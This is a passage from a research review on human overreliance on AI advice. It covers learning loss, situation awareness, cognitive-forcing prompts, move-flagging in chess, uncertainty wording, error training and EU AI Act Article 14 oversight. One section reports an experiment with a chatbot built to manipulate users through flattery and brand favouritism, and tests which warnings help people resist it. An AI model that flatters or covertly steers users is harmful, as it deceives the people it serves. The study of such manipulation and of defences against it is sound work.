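Both groups forgot very little in two days, so the difference came from what they had taken in while working. Some questions were about details of the code students had submitted, and students with ChatGPT attributed only 45% of that code to themselves, compared with 81% for the others. Unsurprisingly, they remembered less about code they hadn't written. It is harder to tell from a combined score whether they had also learned less about programming in general.

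Other experiments had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved performance at first but reduced it once the help was removed (*d* ≈ −0.42), mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. These appear to be the trials reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026).

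AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on a later test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The review reports a gain of 0.27 standard deviations in what seems to be the same experiment, mainly among students who had used the AI to explain concepts. The gains of those who had used it to generate text disappeared once they lost access to the AI. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), people played a game of intercepting moving targets while an AI suggested the best moves. The suggestions neither harmed nor improved their learning.

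Most of these experiments compared AI help with no AI help. They support the idea that people learn less when they let an AI do the thinking, but they can't show whether adding an explanation to advice helps or hurts learning. A programmer who asks why her code failed is also doing something different from a player who sees a chart she didn't ask for.

### From a moment's inattention to a lasting gap

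Losing awareness could also cause players to learn less. A player who stops noticing how her co-diners respond has less experience to draw on in working out when each dish is the better order. To show this, researchers would have to find that explanations lower awareness, that players with lower awareness go on to learn less than others who started with the same knowledge, and that the effect of explanations on learning shrinks after accounting for awareness. For a stronger test, they could restore the lost awareness, for instance by reminding some players of their co-diners' habits, and check whether those players then learned as much as the rest.

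The Diner's Dilemma researchers already have data for the first kind of test, because the same players took the freeze test between the two knowledge tests. But neither the statistical tests in Schaffer and colleagues' 2019 paper on awareness nor Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of learning included both measures.

Schaffer's dissertation includes a separate test of how well players understood the advisor, taken between the second and third games. Explanations raised scores on this test when the advisor worked automatically, but the scores barely predicted final knowledge of the game (β = 0.08, *p* = 0.06). He also found no evidence that any of the mental states he measured accounted for the effect of the advisor's design on learning.

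A rough calculation suggests that lost awareness couldn't explain much of the loss of knowledge anyway. The players who claimed the most familiarity probably lost around 0.37 standard deviations of awareness. If awareness predicts later knowledge as strongly as starting knowledge predicted awareness (0.258), that drop would reduce their knowledge by about 0.10 (0.37 × 0.258), or roughly a fifth of the 0.464 loss in the model. Those players were less than a quarter of the total, so the average loss across all players would be only about 0.02.

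The two losses can also occur separately. A driver who doesn't have to plan her route may watch the traffic more closely and still never learn the way. Over time, though, not knowing the roads could reduce her awareness. If she has never learned that the side road floods, she can see the rain without realising that the road may be flooded.

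## Ways to keep advised users attentive

A driver who doesn't know that the side road floods needs a prompt to think about the rain. Designers can change when the advice arrives, what else is on the screen, how the advisor words its reasons, or how they prepare people to use it. Researchers have tried all four, but they have mostly measured how much wrong advice people accept, and few have paused the task to ask people what was going on.

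| Remedy | What researchers measured | Effect on situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides first, or waits for the advice | Accuracy, acceptance of wrong advice, ratings of the system | Not measured |
| The advisor flags an important moment but recommends nothing | Quality of decisions, then and later | Not measured |
| The user studies the conditions before seeing the advice | Accuracy, agreement with the advisor | Inferred from agreement |
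| The advisor gives a short reason | Acceptance of right and wrong advice, awareness | No reliable gain in the convoy experiments |
| The advisor states its uncertainty | Confidence, accuracy and, in one study, awareness | No further gain when people monitored a robot |
| Users practise with an advisor that fails | How much evidence they check | Not measured |

In the Diner's Dilemma game, players who had sliders showed slightly higher situation awareness but made worse choices. A remedy can therefore improve awareness without improving decisions.

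### Deciding first, or waiting

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors reconsider a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowing the medical term "cognitive forcing" for anything that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reason about it.

The participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In a third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups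 saw the advice immediately.

These are the results for picking the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did far worse than those without AI on meals where the AI's advice was misleading. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

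Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice. Since forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, it is worthwhile only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. This very rough figure assumes that following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice. For a drug dose, following wrong advice could be worse, so forcing could be worthwhile even with a much more reliable AI.

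The ratings only partly support the forcing designs' reputation for being unpopular. People found these designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them less, but neither difference was significant. People who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong, and the abstract's claim of a trade-off rests partly on this correlation. But it could simply mean that people who trust an AI follow it.

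Forcing may also help some people more than others. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that the benefit was clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Only they improved significantly on the full task. But both groups got much better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% for the rest.

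The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether people need to commit to an answer or just need time to look. A driver may not have time for either, since a 30-second wait could make her miss her exit.

### Newer prompts, with mixed results

More recent experiments have tested forcing prompts in other kinds of tasks. None is a direct replication, and the results are less encouraging than those of the original study.

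In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed. Others considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without raising cognitive load. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so asking users which prompt they prefer may be a bad way to choose one. Combining the prompts seemed no better and possibly worse.

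A question about assumptions probably works because it gives the user something to check. If an app displays the question "What does this route assume about the side road?", the driver may think of the flood. The question "What if you left ten minutes later?" is interesting but won't necessarily make her look at the rain.

Writing tasks also let people rely on an AI after deciding for themselves, which they can't do when choosing between two roads. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write answers to personnel questions, using a reference document and an AI's draft. Forcing prompts improved the answers in general but did not significantly reduce the damage from the AI's false statements. People often had a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

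*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that tried to manipulate its users, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. The 150 participants were in five groups:

| Help against manipulation | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning at the moment of manipulation | 53.7% |
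| The same warning, with a required written reply | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning differed significantly from no help (*p* = 0.004 after correction). In one choice, 50% of people with no help picked a hotel that was both worse rated and more expensive, compared with 13% of those given the warning. Requiring a reply had no detectable benefit, but it may not have done any harm, since the two warning groups didn't differ significantly.

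The warning changed people's choices without making them noticeably more aware of the manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and no group flagged significantly more than the group without help. Their ratings of their own awareness didn't rise either. Both measures concern awareness of manipulation, not situation awareness. The researchers counted 54 unanswered questions as resistance. They also reported only how people responded to steering, so a warning that made people suspicious of all advice could have produced the same result.

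*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing did not protect people from biased AI advice.

### Flagging the moment instead of giving the answer

An advisor could also tell the user that a decision matters and leave the choice to her. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, describes a test of this in chess by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues. About 300 people from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments, or gave no help.

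Revealing the move helped players more at that moment, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the next moves. Flagging helped less at first but led to stronger play afterwards. Both were better than no help. For experts, a flag provided over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move. Weaker players gained less from a flag, presumably because they often couldn't find the right move even when they knew there was one. The article gives no figures for the later mistakes, so it is hard to say how much of their initial gain players lost.

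The researchers think players put in less effort when given the answer and were then unprepared for what came next. One player admitted getting lazy and trusting the revealed moves without calculating. This sounds like complacency, but there may be another reason. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that the best move for a perfect player may not be best for a human, who has to find the follow-up moves herself.

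Suppose a chess player is choosing between two moves. The first would win 90% of the time with perfect play afterwards, but only 50% of the time if she continues at her usual standard. The second would win 80% of the time with perfect play and 65% with hers. A chess engine recommends the first move, but she would do better with the second if she has to continue without further advice. After the first move, she might not know how to continue even if she had been paying close attention.

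Both explanations fit the slower, weaker play. The researchers could have distinguished between them by revealing some good moves that were easy to follow up. If players still did worse afterwards, reduced effort would be the more likely cause. The researchers could also have measured situation awareness directly with a freeze test, pausing the game after a revealed move to ask players what the opponent was threatening.

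One risk of flags is that users may assume nothing important is happening when they don't see one. Skitka's students, for example, missed far more of the events their aid failed to announce than people without an aid did. The chess AI was extremely good at identifying critical moments, but an app that warns of most road closures could make a driver less likely to notice the others. A flag is also of little use when there isn't time to think, such as when a pilot is about to collide with another aircraft and needs to know which way to turn.

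### Showing the conditions before the advice

Divya Srivastava and her colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested giving people the facts of a situation before any advice. Participants acted as commanders of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. Some first saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry. They judged whether conditions were safe, then saw the AI's judgement of the same conditions. All participants then studied six charts of the proposed landing, chose to land or abort, saw the AI's choice and made a final decision.

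The AI was always right in the first version, which Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh describe in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. Before seeing the AI's choice, people who knew the conditions agreed with it 80–95% of the time, while those who didn't know them agreed 60–85% of the time. Final agreement was about 90% in every group because people who didn't know the conditions changed their minds to match the AI. The researchers called this over-reliance, but these people were correct to change their minds.

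Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) ran a fairer test in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, giving the task to 90 more people with an AI that was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. People who knew the conditions accepted significantly less wrong advice (*p* = 0.0006), although they still accepted it about 40% of the time. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Everyone in this experiment had decided before seeing the AI's choice, so deciding first did not by itself prevent overreliance.

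*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) then compared the facts about conditions with a one-sentence explanation that named two or three of the charts. The analysis covers 180 people in four groups, which received the facts, the explanation, both, or neither. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People who received neither made the correct final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% in the other three groups. Final agreement with the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

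The researchers concluded that people who saw only the explanation were slightly more inclined to over-rely on the AI. The evidence for this is weak. They measured how often people changed their decision to match the AI's, which includes changes for the better. People with explanations also made about as many correct decisions as those with the facts. The statistical test compared all four groups at once, so it doesn't show that explanations and facts had different effects. The researchers report a *p*-value far below 0.0001, but their *F*-value of 3.469 corresponds to about 0.02. The groups without explanations came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people across all four groups.

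It is also unclear whether the facts made people more attentive or just better informed. The AI failed in certain weather, and only some participants could see the weather and the AI's assessment of the conditions, which was always right. These participants could have caught an error just by noticing that the AI had rated the conditions as risky but still recommended landing. This may still be a good design, but it works as much by giving people the answer as by encouraging them to look for it.

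Despite the titles, none of these studies directly tested whether people's situation awareness improved. The researchers used "shared situation awareness" to mean that a person and the AI had independently made the same choice, and they called this a crude measure. Matching choices don't show awareness, since two drivers can both choose the motorway without either noticing the rain. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't verify a gain in awareness because they had no comparable measure for people who hadn't seen the conditions. The abstract of the journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, still lists better situation awareness among the findings.

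### Changing how the advisor speaks

Shortening an explanation is the easiest change to make. In the convoy experiments, a few words about the hazard helped people reject bad advice, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. A short explanation can still be useless if it gives the user nothing to check.

Telling users when the AI is unsure has had mixed results. In the meal experiment, people who saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. But the wording may matter. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and were more accurate. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear,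 but" had a weaker effect that was not significant. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a language model's accuracy when its explanations reflected the model's confidence.

This only helps if the advisor is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose that an advisor errs 5% of the time and says it is unsure about 20% of its recommendations, which contain 80% of its errors. It is then wrong in 20% of the cases it is unsure about and 1.25% of the rest. With a loss of 100 from an error and a cost of 3 for a check that always works, the user should check only the uncertain cases:

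| What the user checks | Expected loss per recommendation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 |
| Everything | 3.0 |
| Only the uncertain cases | 1.6 |

If the advisor sounded unsure about everything, she would be back to checking all of its advice or none of it.

An advisor can also tell users what to look for, such as water under the railway bridge. In the X-ray study, clinicians given a card with this kind of guidance spent longer looking but didn't reject detectably more of the AI's mistakes.

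AI companies have published guidelines on how their models should speak to users. Anthropic, in the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if she has said she wants to improve. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking. OpenAI tells its models in its Model Spec to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more inclined to do so when the stakes are high.

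These aims are sensible, but neither document reports testing whether pursuing them makes users more attentive. Reliance that a user endorses can also leave her inattentive. For example, a driver may be happy to let an app choose her route but still want to notice a sign saying the road is closed.

### Training users to expect mistakes

People who use a reliable advisor may not see it fail for a long time. If it errs 2% of the time, someone who tries it on 50 cases has a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.98⁵⁰). Trainers can plant errors so that users encounter some during training.

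Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested in 2008 whether people check an automated aid's advice more thoroughly if they have seen it fail during training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information participants looked at before accepting a diagnosis, which measures complacency more directly than counting errors does. Participants who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more, but still not everything they should have. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study was so small.

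Planting errors in training can also make users trust the advisor too little. If the advice is wrong in a quarter of the training cases, users may expect the real advisor to be wrong that often and reject good advice. Trainers should therefore tell people how often the advisor fails in practice and, if possible, in which kinds of case.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors practise in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, make their own assessment first, and pause when the advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside. This combination is reasonable, but it has not been tested as a programme.

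Telling people about automation bias seems to reduce some errors. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training about the bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the aid didn't flag). A warning to double-check advice reminds people to check when advice arrives, but is less useful when the aid gives none.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

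Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically. The Act separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

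The rules were originally due to apply to most of these uses from 2 August 2026, and a year later to AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because the original Act's dates for Article 14 are unreliable, anyone who has to comply should check the amended text.

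Article 14 doesn't specify how attentive an overseer must be or how to measure attentiveness. A provider could use the manual to warn users about automation bias, but there is little evidence that warnings given in advance work. In *AI Watchdog*, a briefing made no significant difference, and in Skitka's study, training did not reduce omission errors. An interface that makes advice easy to check would probably help an overseer more than a reminder to check it.

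For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the article also generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's 2000 experiment gives some reason to doubt that adding a second person helps, because pairs missed as many unannounced events as people working alone and followed wrong directives just as often. But those pairs worked together, so each person may have left some of the checking to the other. Separate verification could avoid that if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.
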